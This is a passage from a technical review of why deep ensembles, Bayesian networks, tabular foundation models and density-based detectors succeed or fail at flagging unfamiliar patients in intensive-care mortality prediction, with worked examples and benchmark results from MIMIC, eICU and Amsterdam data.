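- It applies to continuous features. A yes-or-no feature such as dialysis can't grow without limit, and Ulmer and Cinà say that discrete features need a different approach.
- Multiplication has no effect on a standardised value of exactly 0, the value that Ulmer and colleagues gave to missing measurements.
- The growing feature must become extreme.

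The theorem fits the feature-scaling test almost exactly, but it hardly applies to elective admissions or patients with thyroid disorders. Their readings mostly lie within the usual range, so the ensembles' failure on those groups needs another explanation.

The proof also covers only ReLU and similar piecewise-linear units. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) warns that people often overstate results of this kind, which don't automatically extend to smooth units. When Rocha and colleagues measured a network using the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, it diverged in both directions, even though the GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs but close to zero for large negative ones. GELU networks therefore seem likely to have a similar problem, while transformers appear to be less overconfident.

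Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images either, because pixel values have a fixed range. This may be one reason ensembles have done better on images, as in *probly*. Even on patient records, disagreement isn't always low. When *Not Just How Much, But Where* tested a five-member ensemble on MIMIC-III, newborns had on average 2.3 times as much mutual information as the familiar patients.

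### When the output doesn't flatten

If the final conversion hides disagreement, an ensemble without that step should be better at detecting shifts. Regression models provide a test because they predict a quantity and usually don't squeeze it into a fixed range. If the five logits in the example were themselves the predictions, their standard deviation would grow from 0.14 at *z* = 1 to 2.8 at *z* = 20. A classifier loses this growing disagreement only when it turns the logits into risks.

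Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026), in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, tested a regression ensemble of ten networks. The networks used the activity of 2,089 genes and a drug's chemical structure to predict the concentration at which the drug inhibits a cancer cell line. The main dataset contained 292,165 measurements from 924 cell lines and 367 drugs. Each network predicted an average response and a variance representing the expected measurement noise. The differences between the ten averages served as the epistemic uncertainty.

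In one test, Iversen and colleagues shifted every feature up or down at random, by amounts from 0.01 to 1. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was one of the most sensitive scores. It responded even to small shifts and rose as they grew. The variance predicted by a single network barely responded. A single network can learn how noisy familiar measurements are, but there are no other members' predictions to compare with its own.

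They also trained on one drug-screening project and tested on others. Disagreement flagged leukaemia samples taken from patients and measured in another laboratory, as well as cell lines whose gene activity had been measured with a different technology. But when the technology was the same, leaving mainly differences between the cell lines and the screens, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

The stronger results support the idea that flattening hides disagreement, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Iversen and colleagues didn't test a classification version of the same task. They also trained each member on a different resample of the data, which makes members more varied, and their artificial shifts changed every feature at once instead of just one. The weaker result matters just as much for hospitals, because even without flattening, the ensemble had trouble recognising a different population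 measured in a familiar way, and most of the withheld patient groups differed in that way.

Decision trees don't continue a trend beyond their data. A tree uses fixed thresholds to sort inputs into groups called leaves, so readings of 20 and 2,000 usually fall in the same leaf. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* suggests that unfamiliar data often fall in leaves with mixed outcomes, which would raise aleatoric uncertainty as well. That could explain why epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar data less dependably for its tree ensembles than for its neural networks. The networks were also classifiers, so disagreement can still be useful in some classification tasks despite flattening.

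In the drug-response study, disagreement among the trees in a random forest stayed almost constant until the artificial shifts exceeded 0.4, then rose suddenly. Iversen and colleagues suspect that the trees' fixed thresholds caused this.

### Everyday photographs in an eye clinic

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues found that a medical classifier's uncertainty did not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina, and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across MC dropout runs. This score identified difficult diagnoses well, and the networks became more accurate when doctors took over the most uncertain cases.

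Leibig and colleagues then gave the networks 49,101 everyday photographs. Uncertainty was higher on average for these than for the retinal images, but not by enough to separate the two reliably. The separation depended partly on which diagnosis the networks had learned to make, and was better for moderate disease than for mild disease, which is harder to detect.

They again explain this by the decision boundary. Training leaves some doubt about where the boundary should run, and uncertainty is high wherever it could plausibly pass. This is true of only some places far from the data. It is also true of many familiar retinal images, because there is no sharp line between a healthy eye and a mildly diseased one. Even when a strange image gets high uncertainty, it can be hard to tell apart from familiar images whose diagnosis is unclear.

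Retinal images from a second source, the Messidor dataset, had lower average uncertainty than the test images from the training source. The networks also diagnosed them more accurately, so the lower uncertainty was reasonable. But anyone who used uncertainty to detect images from a new source would have ranked the training source as the less familiar of the two.

Leibig and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the 512 numbers that the classifier's last hidden layer produced for each image. Its reconstruction errors clearly separated the everyday photographs from the retinal images, and were slightly higher for Messidor than for the familiar source. This is an early medical example of an autoencoder outperforming a classifier's uncertainty. However, this autoencoder used features that the classifier had already extracted, whereas the intensive-care autoencoders used the patient's record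 itself.

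## Do small samples, rare outcomes or too little disagreement explain the failure?

The flattening of extreme risks doesn't explain why ensembles miss patient groups whose readings are mostly ordinary. Other possible causes are too few training patients, the rarity of death, and ensemble members that are too alike. Small samples seem to explain the least. The rarity of death explains much of the results for unusually healthy groups, and a lack of useful disagreement between members is probably the most general cause.

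### Few patients need not mean more disagreement

With fewer training patients, more settings of a network's weights fit the data, so the members of an ensemble should differ more. Meijerink and colleagues tried smaller training sets and more flexible models in artificial examples with two features, but the ensemble was always confident in some regions far from the data.

Their examples suggest why. One class clustered around (2, 2) and the other around (−1, −1), so almost any boundary that separates them leaves (50, 50) on the first cluster's side. Members trained on less data disagree more about exactly where the boundary runs. But to disagree about (50, 50), a member would have to get the direction of the trend wrong, and even a small sample is usually enough to prevent that.

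A small sample can also make predictions look more certain than they should. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) points out that models developed on few patients tend to predict risks that are too extreme, and extreme risks have low entropy.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured how mutual information depends on the amount of training data and the size of the network. In theory, it should fall as data are added and rise with the number of weights. They first trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Contrary to theory, mutual information rose as they added training images up to about a thousand, and fell only beyond that. With very few training images, it was also about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs, so it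 gave little indication of which classifications were wrong.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the width of simpler networks and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information, contrary to theory. On the photographs, mutual information dipped in large networks trained on few images, where theory predicts a peak. They call this dip "the hole." The larger networks were no less accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the dip.

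The dip also affected detection. When the out-of-domain images were house numbers, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few photographs and for small networks trained on many. Fellaji and Pennerath cannot yet explain the second result. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected the house numbers well.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes that a wide network may already average over many smaller networks inside it. Suppose small networks give an unfamiliar patient a risk of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. A large ensemble of these networks has a mutual information of about 0.37. If each member instead averages 64 small networks, most members give a risk within 0.05 of 0.5. Mutual information then drops to about 0.005, even though the small networks disagree as much as before.

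Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean worse detection, because AUROC depends only on how patients rank. When Kirsch widened networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell, yet the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. In another experiment, the AUROC slowly declined as Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on photographs into larger and larger sub-ensembles.

These image results fit the intensive-care failures only partly. Meijerink and colleagues' networks had about 82,000 weights each and were trained on 14,681 stays, which is between five and six weights per stay. Ulmer and colleagues' networks, trained on the Boston data, had fewer than 18,000 weights for about as many stays, and their ensembles failed too. Meijerink and colleagues' ensembles also missed the patients with pancreatic disorders, even though leaving out those 319 stays barely shrinks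 the training set.

### When the withheld group is most of the data

Sample size matters more when emergency admissions are the group excluded from training. At most 2,840 elective stays then remain, with about 97 deaths. If 70% of those stays are used for training, roughly the share in both studies, the model learns from about 68 deaths, compared with about 1,940 in the full training set.

Withholding emergency admissions from training therefore makes emergency patients unfamiliar to the model and also makes the model much less reliable for everyone. Because the model then has so few deaths to learn from, modest differences in features or network size could plausibly explain why the two studies' ensembles had such different results on these patients.

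A useful control would be to train an ensemble on 2,840 randomly chosen stays, including both emergency and elective ones, and then compare its novelty scores for new patients of each kind. Both kinds would be familiar to this ensemble, so if the emergency patients still had higher scores, unfamiliarity could not be the reason.

### When healthy patients look familiar

Elective patients probably had low predictive entropy because few of them die. The table shows the entropy three patients would have if a model trained on emergency admissions predicted everyone's risk perfectly. These values are inferred from the death rates and are not results from either study.

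| Patient | Real risk of death | Entropy without class weighting | Model's output with class weighting | Entropy with class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average elective patient | 3.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Average emergency patient | 14.8% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Very sick patient | 60% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

With or without weighting, the elective patient has lower entropy than the average emergency patient, despite being out-of-domain. An AUROC below 0.5 on this group is therefore unsurprising. It could occur even with a flawless risk model, and adding members to the ensemble would not help.

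The weighting counts each death as much as 5.8 survivors, the ratio of survivors to deaths among emergency admissions. With this weighting, the very sick patient's score changes from the highest to the lowest.

Meijerink and colleagues had a good reason to use weighting. Without it, their models were most confident about survivors, so discarding the most uncertain predictions removed a disproportionate share of the deaths, and the models ranked the remaining patients less well. Weighting solved this problem because the confident predictions then included both outcomes.

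The drawback is that the outputs no longer represent real risks. Meijerink and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and intercept to the logits, and this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk to about two percentage points. A hospital using entropy as a novelty score would have to decide whether to calculate it before or after this correction. Changing the intercept changes which patients have an output of 0.5, so the two versions would flag different people.

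Mutual information depends on risk too. If the members' logits for a patient have a small standard deviation *s* and the average risk is *p*, then approximately

*I* ≈ ½ *p*(1 − *p*) *s*²

For the same *s*, a patient with a 50% risk has 7.6 times the mutual information of a patient with a 3.4% risk. The members' logits would have to vary 2.8 times as much for the low-risk patient to get the same score.

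Differences in risk can't explain every failure. Women and patients with thyroid disorders died about as often as other patients, so their risk wouldn't raise or lower the entropy of the predictions for them. An ensemble could detect these patients only if its members disagreed about them because the patients were unfamiliar.

### Disagreement that mostly follows the risk

*Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records* found that ensemble members trained on the same health records varied considerably in their predictions for the same patient, sometimes enough to change the best decision. The usual measures of overall performance did not reveal this variation. But ensemble members normally share the same training patients, architecture and any biases in the data, so they can make the same mistake even when they differ over details.

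In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much information the disagreement adds to the predicted risk. They trained an ensemble of 33 transformer neural networks on the same 21,139 stays from Boston, and also trained a Bayesian transformer, which had probability distributions for some of its weights. They discarded the half of the test patients with the highest uncertainty and measured how well each model ranked the rest by risk of death.

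Discarding the patients with the highest predictive entropy raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.075, and discarding those with the highest mutual information raised it by 0.056. But mutual information was high mainly for patients whose outcome was unclear anyway. Lindenmeyer and colleagues therefore sorted patients into bands of similar predicted risk and discarded those with the highest mutual information within each band. The gain fell from 0.056 to 0.014 for the ensemble and from 0.037 to 0.002 for the Bayesian transformer.

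They also measured disagreement between the logits, before conversion to risks compresses it. This reversed the link with risk, so that disagreement was largest for the most confident predictions, and discarding the patients with the most disagreement lowered the ensemble's AUROC by 0.056. Discarding patients this way within bands of similar risk made almost no difference, so the disagreement not explained by risk was still of little use.

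However, all these patients came from the usual population, so there may have been little novelty to detect. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about out-of-domain patients, and the paper's hospital data don't fully support its conclusion that these methods can't reliably recognise them.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues' explanation is still useful because it applies to patients with unfamiliar combinations of ordinary readings. They generated artificial data with one feature, where neighbouring clusters of points alternated between high and low values. When they removed some clusters, the trained network connected the remaining ones with straight lines. Several networks trained on the same clusters would probably produce much the same lines, so their predictions would agree in the gaps even though they had no data there.

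A patient with a new combination of familiar abnormalities may lie in a similar gap, surrounded by groups the ensemble members have learned. That would explain why the ensembles missed so many withheld groups. This is still a conjecture for real records, because a demonstration with one feature can't show how networks interpolate when there are hundreds.

### Would more varied members help?

Anchored ensembles are a direct attempt to make members differ. For classification, each member minimises its average prediction error plus the penalty

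(1/*N*) × the sum over all weights of (*w* − *a*)² / (2*v*)

where *N* is the number of training patients, *w* is a weight, *a* is that member's random anchor for it and *v* is the variance of the distribution the anchors come from. Because of the division by *N*, the anchors matter less as data accumulate. With 2,000 training patients, the penalty counts about seven times as much as it would with 14,681.

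Pearce and colleagues designed this method to approximate Bayesian inference, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data and the starting assumptions. They show that the approximation usually gives the members too little variety. In the simplest case, there is one weight, with variance *v* before the data are seen and *S* after exact inference. The members' weights then have variance *S*²/*v*. If *S* is a tenth of *v*, the members have only a tenth of the variance they should. If the data contain no information about the weight, *S* equals *v* and the members' variance is exactly right.

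Anchoring therefore works best for weights that have no effect on predictions for training patients but may affect predictions for new ones. Extreme readings seem more likely to make such weights affect predictions than unusual combinations of ordinary readings. This could be why anchored ensembles did comparatively well on scaled features but not on withheld groups in experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, although they did not test this explanation.

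D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee that models will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a case with only two possible models, which give different predictions everywhere.

Suppose there are only two candidate models, and both seem equally plausible at first. One gives every patient a 10% risk of death, and the other gives every patient 20%. After 1,000 adults, of whom 100 die, the odds in favour of the first model are more than a quadrillion to one. A newborn then gets a predicted risk of 10% with practically no epistemic uncertainty, even though the data contain no newborns. The calculation is correct, but it starts from the assumption that newborns and adults have the same risk.

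D'Angelo and Henning show that a Gaussian process can avoid this problem if it uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats two patients' outcomes as related only when their records are close. With one training patient and no measurement noise, the variance of the prediction for a new patient at distance *d* is

1 − exp(−*d*²/*l*²)

where *l* sets how quickly the influence of a training patient fades. The variance is 0 at *d* = 0, 0.63 at *d* = *l* and almost 1 at *d* = 3*l*. With more patients, it is lowest where the training data are densest. In effect, such a model contains a density-based detector.

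D'Angelo and Henning calculated the exact Bayesian uncertainty of infinitely wide ReLU networks, but on a small artificial dataset it was not a good guide to where the data lay. They got similar results for networks of ordinary width using a slow but accurate sampling method. Weak approximations therefore can't fully explain why Bayesian neural networks fail.

There may also be a trade-off between accuracy and flagging out-of-domain inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a repeating wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumed the pattern repeats. The second had about half the test error (0.014 compared with 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. Its confidence there is justified if the wave continues, but otherwise leads to confident mistakes.

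### Networks that measure distance

A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process that has an RBF kernel. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The design aims to keep patients with different records apart inside the network, and the Gaussian process assigns higher uncertainty to patients further from the training data.

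Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, compared SNGP with a conventional ensemble on MIMIC-III. The ensemble had eight transformers of different sizes, and the SNGP version averaged four. The two predicted deaths about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.858 for the ensemble and 0.855 for SNGP.

The researchers simulated unfamiliar patients by altering a varying share of the entries in real records. They replaced entries with random input in one test and with entries from other patients in the other, so that each entry in the second test was realistic but the combination might not be. They set each threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients.

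| Altered patients missed | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random input | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP did better on both tests, and the ranges across repeated runs did not overlap. On the harder test, which is more relevant to hospitals, SNGP still missed more than a fifth of the altered patients even though it flagged three in ten ordinary ones. Some of the misses may be reasonable, because many entries are routine readings of heart rate or blood pressure, and swapping a few of these between patients may leave an ordinary record.

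The transformer may have weakened SNGP. Its attention layers, which combine information from different entries, don't preserve distances, and neither does its final step, which averages over all entries. On artificial data, where simpler networks preserved distances throughout, SNGP detected every out-of-domain point. The ensemble missed almost all of the out-of-domain points in the gaps between groups.

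The altered patients are also artificial, and some may have combinations of readings that no real person could have. Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested only fairly simple ensembles. The study is good reason to measure distance explicitly, but it is not evidence that SNGP would recognise elective patients or a new disease.

### Models designed for small tables

Tabular foundation models offer a different approach to small samples. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer trained on huge numbers of artificial datasets. A hospital gives it a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with the new patients, and it predicts the new patients' risks without further training. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction implied by its artificial datasets,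 so its uncertainty depends heavily on how its developers designed those datasets.

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN predict well, but not consistently better than older methods. In *TabTune* (2025), TabPFN-2.5 had the best accuracy on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, but the next best model was close behind (0.835 compared with 0.833). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve clinical tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on a small diabetes table (0.842 compared with 0.828). It scored lower on MIMIC (0.792 compared with 0.819) and eICU (0.759 compared with 0.792).

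Rare outcomes can still worsen calibration. According to *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, earlier clinical studies found TabPFN's risks well calibrated in some settings but less so when the outcome was rare. Predictions can also be worse for unfamiliar groups. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models and found that they generally predicted less well after a distribution shift, with AUROC falling by up to 0.06.

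There is less evidence on whether their uncertainty reveals such shifts. In simple artificial tests, McCarter found that TabPFN was uncertain outside the range of its training data. *GOTabPFN* (2026) tested a variant on the Colon dataset. The variant's average confidence was 0.967 on ordinary records, 0.810 on random noise and 0.795 after the researchers shuffled the values within each column. The last result is encouraging because shuffling keeps every value realistic and changes only the combinations. But these are averages from one dataset, and they don't show how much the scores for ordinary and altered records overlapped.

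TabPFN also returns a single risk that already averages over the possible explanations of the data. Used on its own, it has no separate members whose disagreement a hospital could measure, so a confident prediction for an unfamiliar patient looks the same as one for a familiar patient. A research brief in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) states, without testing it, that such models have no internal mechanism to recognise a task they were not trained for. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a separate detector for shifts that harm these models' predictions.

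## Do other novelty detectors do better than autoencoders on patient records?

Some other detectors do better on particular tests, but none has been better on all of them. On intensive-care records from Amsterdam, a normalizing flow picked out COVID-19 patients much more reliably than autoencoders did. In a larger comparison on two American databases, the autoencoder was one of the most consistent detectors, while the flow did best on one test and worse than guessing on another. Detectors mostly failed on patients who differed only slightly from the training population.

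### How the rivals score a patient

A normalizing flow scores a record by its likelihood. The version used in both medical comparisons takes the features in order. It predicts a mean and standard deviation for each feature from the earlier ones, then uses these two numbers to standardise the patient's value.

In the example of two blood pressures with a correlation of 0.9, if a patient's systolic pressure is 2 standard deviations above average, the flow predicts a mean arterial pressure 1.8 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The patient at (2, −2) is 8.7 of these smaller standard deviations below the prediction. Squaring and adding the two standardised values, 2 and −8.7, gives 80, the same distance PPCA gave this patient. The methods agree here because the relationship is a straight line. Unlike PPCA, a flow can also learn a curved relationship, or a spread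 that depends on the other readings.

Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of training patients around a new patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbors in the training data. Suppose a new patient lies 1 unit from these neighbors. If the neighbors lie only 0.1 units from one another, the density around the new patient is about a tenth of theirs, and the LOF score is about 10. If they also lie 1 unit apart, as they might in a small group that appears in the training data, the score is about 1 and the patient looks ordinary. LOF should therefore raise fewer false alarms about small groups than autoencoders, which often reconstruct them poorly.

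Flows and LOF ignore the outcome, as autoencoders do. Post-hoc detectors instead compute a novelty score from a classifier that is already trained. The simplest uses the maximum class probability. Others use the classifier's hidden layer, the set of numbers from which it calculates the risk. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average hidden values of the patients who died and of those who survived. For a new patient with hidden values *h*, it computes

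(*h* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *m*)

for each of the two averages *m* and takes the smaller result as the novelty score. *C* is the covariance matrix of the hidden values. This is PPCA's distance formula applied to a different set of numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular distribution and uses the distance from *h* to the *k*-th closest training patient.

Measuring distance in the hidden layer avoids the flattening that keeps an ensemble from flagging extreme records. In the earlier example with one reading, a value of 20 gave the five members logits between 15 and 23, compared with about 0 for an ordinary patient. Those logits all convert to risks of practically 1, but they are still very far from the ordinary patient's logit. However, the hidden layer is trained to predict death, so it may discard readings that have little to do with death, and distances in that layer can't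 show when a discarded reading is strange.

### Amsterdam: a clear win for the flow

Zadorozhny and colleagues compared an autoencoder, a VAE, PPCA, LOF, a flow and DUE, a network that preserves distances and ends in a Gaussian process, much like SNGP. They left out ensembles and other measures of a classifier's confidence because of the 2020 results. Each record had 56 features, 49 of them continuous.

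The COVID-19 test used 130 confirmed patients and 140 suspected ones. The flow had an AUROC above 0.90 for both groups. The autoencoder, the VAE and PPCA exceeded 0.70 for the confirmed patients, which is "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. PPCA also scores patients by likelihood, so likelihood alone can't explain the flow's lead. The flow may do better because it captures nonlinear relationships between readings.

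The flow may not have detected the disease. The public version of the Amsterdam data covers 2003 to 2016, so the training records were probably years older than the pandemic, and a separate national project collected the COVID-19 records. The flow may have responded partly to changes in treatment or record-keeping. Its similar success with suspected patients adds to the doubt, since some of them presumably had another illness. Patients admitted in 2020 for unrelated reasons would have made a good control group.

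The flow also led on most of the other tests:

- **Days before discharge.** After training on patients' last day in the unit, every detector except DUE had a higher AUROC the further patients were from discharge, and the flow was nearly perfect by four or five days before it.
- **Drugs for the heart and circulation.** The flow reached 0.97 to 0.98 on patients who had received norepinephrine or enoximone in the last 24 hours.
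- **Ventilators and blood filtration.** Most detectors gave these patients higher scores, with the clearest separation for the flow. No feature stated directly that a patient was on a machine, but the features included tidal volume and the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, which are strong hints of ventilation.

In one test, the flow did poorly at detecting patients who died in the unit and had an autopsy. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that categorical features caused this, because the test used a version of the data in which 84 of 150 features were categorical. The explanation is reasonable, but there were only four such patients, too few to estimate the AUROC reliably.

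These groups are more useful test cases for a hospital than patients with an altered sensor reading, but many of them were probably sicker than the patients in the training data. Patients are usually sicker if they need a ventilator or norepinephrine, or if they are several days from discharge rather than about to leave. The results may therefore reflect how well the detectors find sicker patients more than how well they find equally sick patients of an unfamiliar kind.

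### The largest comparison on patient records

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested seven density-based and 17 post-hoc detectors on MIMIC-IV and eICU. They applied each post-hoc detector to a plain network, a ResNet, which adds shortcuts around its layers, and a transformer. Excluding short stays and records with missing values left 18,180 patients in MIMIC-IV and 54,826 in eICU. The figures below come from their 2023 preprint; the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* published the study in 2025.

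Near groups come from the same database as the training patients, and far groups come from the other database. For the near tests in the table, the training groups are Caucasian patients, patients over 70, and patients who first went to the cardiac vascular intensive care unit. Everyone else in the database is out-of-domain. All figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Far, trained on eICU | Far, trained on MIMIC-IV | Ethnicity, eICU | Age, eICU | First care unit, MIMIC-IV | Age, MIMIC-IV |
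|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| LOF | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.560 | 0.495 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.516 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
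| Maximum class probability, plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Maximum class probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

On far data, the autoencoder, PPCA, LOF and the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet all performed almost perfectly in both directions, so the differences between them hardly matter. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detection of far groups appears almost solved. That may overstate the result, because some of this success could again come from differences in charting habits.

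The Mahalanobis result changes the conclusion of the 2020 studies, in which novelty scores from classifiers mostly failed. The same ResNet had an AUROC of 0.195 on eICU patients when the novelty score was its maximum class probability, and 0.997 when the score was the Mahalanobis distance. Evidently its hidden layer contained plenty of information about which patients were unfamiliar, but the final step, which produced the class probabilities, removed it.

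A hospital would still have to choose the network carefully. On the far test for eICU, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.843 with the plain network and 0.841 with the transformer. Accuracy is not a guide to this choice, because the transformer predicted deaths best on both databases (0.891 and 0.801, compared with 0.879 and 0.773 for the ResNet) but gave worse Mahalanobis scores on far data. An autoencoder avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the risk model.

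The flow was the least predictable of the good detectors. When trained on eICU, it perfectly separated MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients. But when trained on the cardiac vascular unit, it scored 0.318 on patients from other units, so it usually rated them as more familiar than new patients from the unit itself. The preprint doesn't explain this result. An unusually stable group from outside the training data can get high likelihoods, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions. That explanation seems incomplete here, because PPCA scored 0.751 on the same patients.

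The flow may also have had too little training data. Its other clear failure (0.440) came when it was trained on patients who had surgery on the day of admission, again a narrow group within the smaller database. Correlated features may also have contributed. This benchmark had 42 features for each measurement taken over time, many of them nearly redundant, whereas the Amsterdam data mostly had one or two per measurement. Strong correlations of this kind are a suspected cause of flows' failures on images.

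DUE did not do well here either. It detected eICU patients after training on MIMIC-IV (0.982), but not MIMIC-IV patients after training on eICU (0.734). Its results on the near groups were mostly close to 0.5. Measuring distance inside a network helped SNGP with altered records, but it does not guarantee that a method will work on real groups.

### A transformer that is less overconfident

In the feature-scaling test on eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.805 at a factor of 10 to 0.900 at a factor of 1,000. Over the same range, the AUROC of the plain network's maximum class probability fell from 0.405 to 0.142, which repeats the 2020 result on newer data. The AUROC of the transformer's maximum class probability rose from 0.509 to 0.713.

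The transformer was less overconfident, but still much worse at detection than the autoencoder. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues plotted its confidence on artificial data with two features, confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others. They attribute this to the attention mechanism, which relates the features to one another. Layer normalisation may be a simpler explanation. It repeatedly rescales the transformer's internal values to a standard size, so a huge reading can't push the logit towards infinity as it does in a plain ReLU network. This rescaling would also shrink distances in the hidden layer, which fits the transformer's weaker Mahalanobis result at a factor of 10 (0.599, compared with 0.744 for the ResNet).

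Even at a factor of 1,000, no detector exceeded 0.92. One reason may be that some features are zero, such as the standard deviation of a reading that never changed, so multiplying them has no effect.

None of the 24 detectors was a deep ensemble. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with newly trained networks, but they averaged the AUROCs rather than the networks' predictions. The benchmark confirms that single networks can be badly overconfident on patient records, but it does not directly compare autoencoders with ensembles or show whether an ensemble of transformers would do better than the ensembles of 2020.

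### Why near groups defeat every detector

On the tests that split patients by age or sex, almost every detector had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.57. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), who reused part of the benchmark in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, explain that the feature used to split the patients is then removed. Detectors therefore had to recognise younger patients without seeing anyone's age.

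Younger and older patients surely differ in many measurements, but many small differences may not be enough for even a good detector to flag a patient as unfamiliar. For example, suppose each patient has 50 independent features, all with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among familiar patients. In an unfamiliar group, every average is 0.2 higher.

A detector designed for exactly this shift would add up the 50 features. Familiar patients' totals average 0 and unfamiliar patients' totals average 10, both with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If we pick one patient from each group at random, the unfamiliar patient's total minus the familiar patient's is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(50 + 50) = 10. This difference is positive unless it falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, so the unfamiliar patient has the higher total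 84% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.84.

A detector trained only on familiar patients has no information about whether the features will rise or fall in unfamiliar ones. It can add up squared deviations from the average, which treats high and low values alike. Familiar patients' sums average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Unfamiliar patients' sums average 50 × (1 + 0.2²) = 52, with a standard deviation of about 10.4. The difference between a random unfamiliar patient's sum and a random familiar patient's sum averages 2, with a standard deviation of 14.4, so the AUROC is only about 0.55. One of the 50 features alone would do just as well if the direction of its shift were known.

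| Shift in each feature | AUROC when designed for the shift | AUROC from squared deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1 standard deviation | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

This resembles the benchmark, where the same detectors are nearly perfect on far groups and nearly useless on near ones. Counting significant features would be misleading here, as with the elective patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, nearly all 50 features would differ significantly, yet the detector that adds up squares would barely beat guessing.

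Better engineering can't fully close this gap. If shifts in every direction are equally likely, no score in this example can have a higher average AUROC than the sum of squares, so a detector can do better on some shifts only by doing worse on others. A detector that treats a higher sum of features as more novel gets an AUROC of 0.84 when the features rise, but 0.16 when they fall by the same amount. A classifier's confidence also detects shifts in some directions better than others, because it ranks patients by where they lie in relation to one decision boundary. That could explain why its results vary so widely.

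Real features are not independent, which makes a small shift easier to detect if it breaks a close relationship between features and harder to detect if it follows their usual relationships. Patients who first went to other care units may have been easier to detect because most patients in a cardiac vascular unit have similar conditions and treatments, so other patients differ from them by more than small shifts in feature averages.

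Even the slight success on ethnicity may have little to do with unfamiliarity. The autoencoder gave everyone else somewhat higher scores after training on Caucasian patients (0.551), but slightly lower scores after training on African American patients (0.474). PPCA, the flow and the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet followed the same pattern. Detectors that responded mainly to what was missing from their training data would have scored above 0.5 both times. It seems more likely that African American patients' records in eICU were slightly more varied or extreme, which raised their scores whichever group a detector was trained on.

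### A later detector on the same benchmark

Canevaro and colleagues proposed a post-hoc detector based on a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). A KAN learns a separate curve for each input. Each curve is built from short overlapping pieces, and training mostly changes the pieces near values that occur in the training data. The detector compares the trained curves with those of an untrained copy at a new patient's values. If at least half of the curves have barely changed at those values, the patient gets a high novelty score, because the training data probably contained few similar values.

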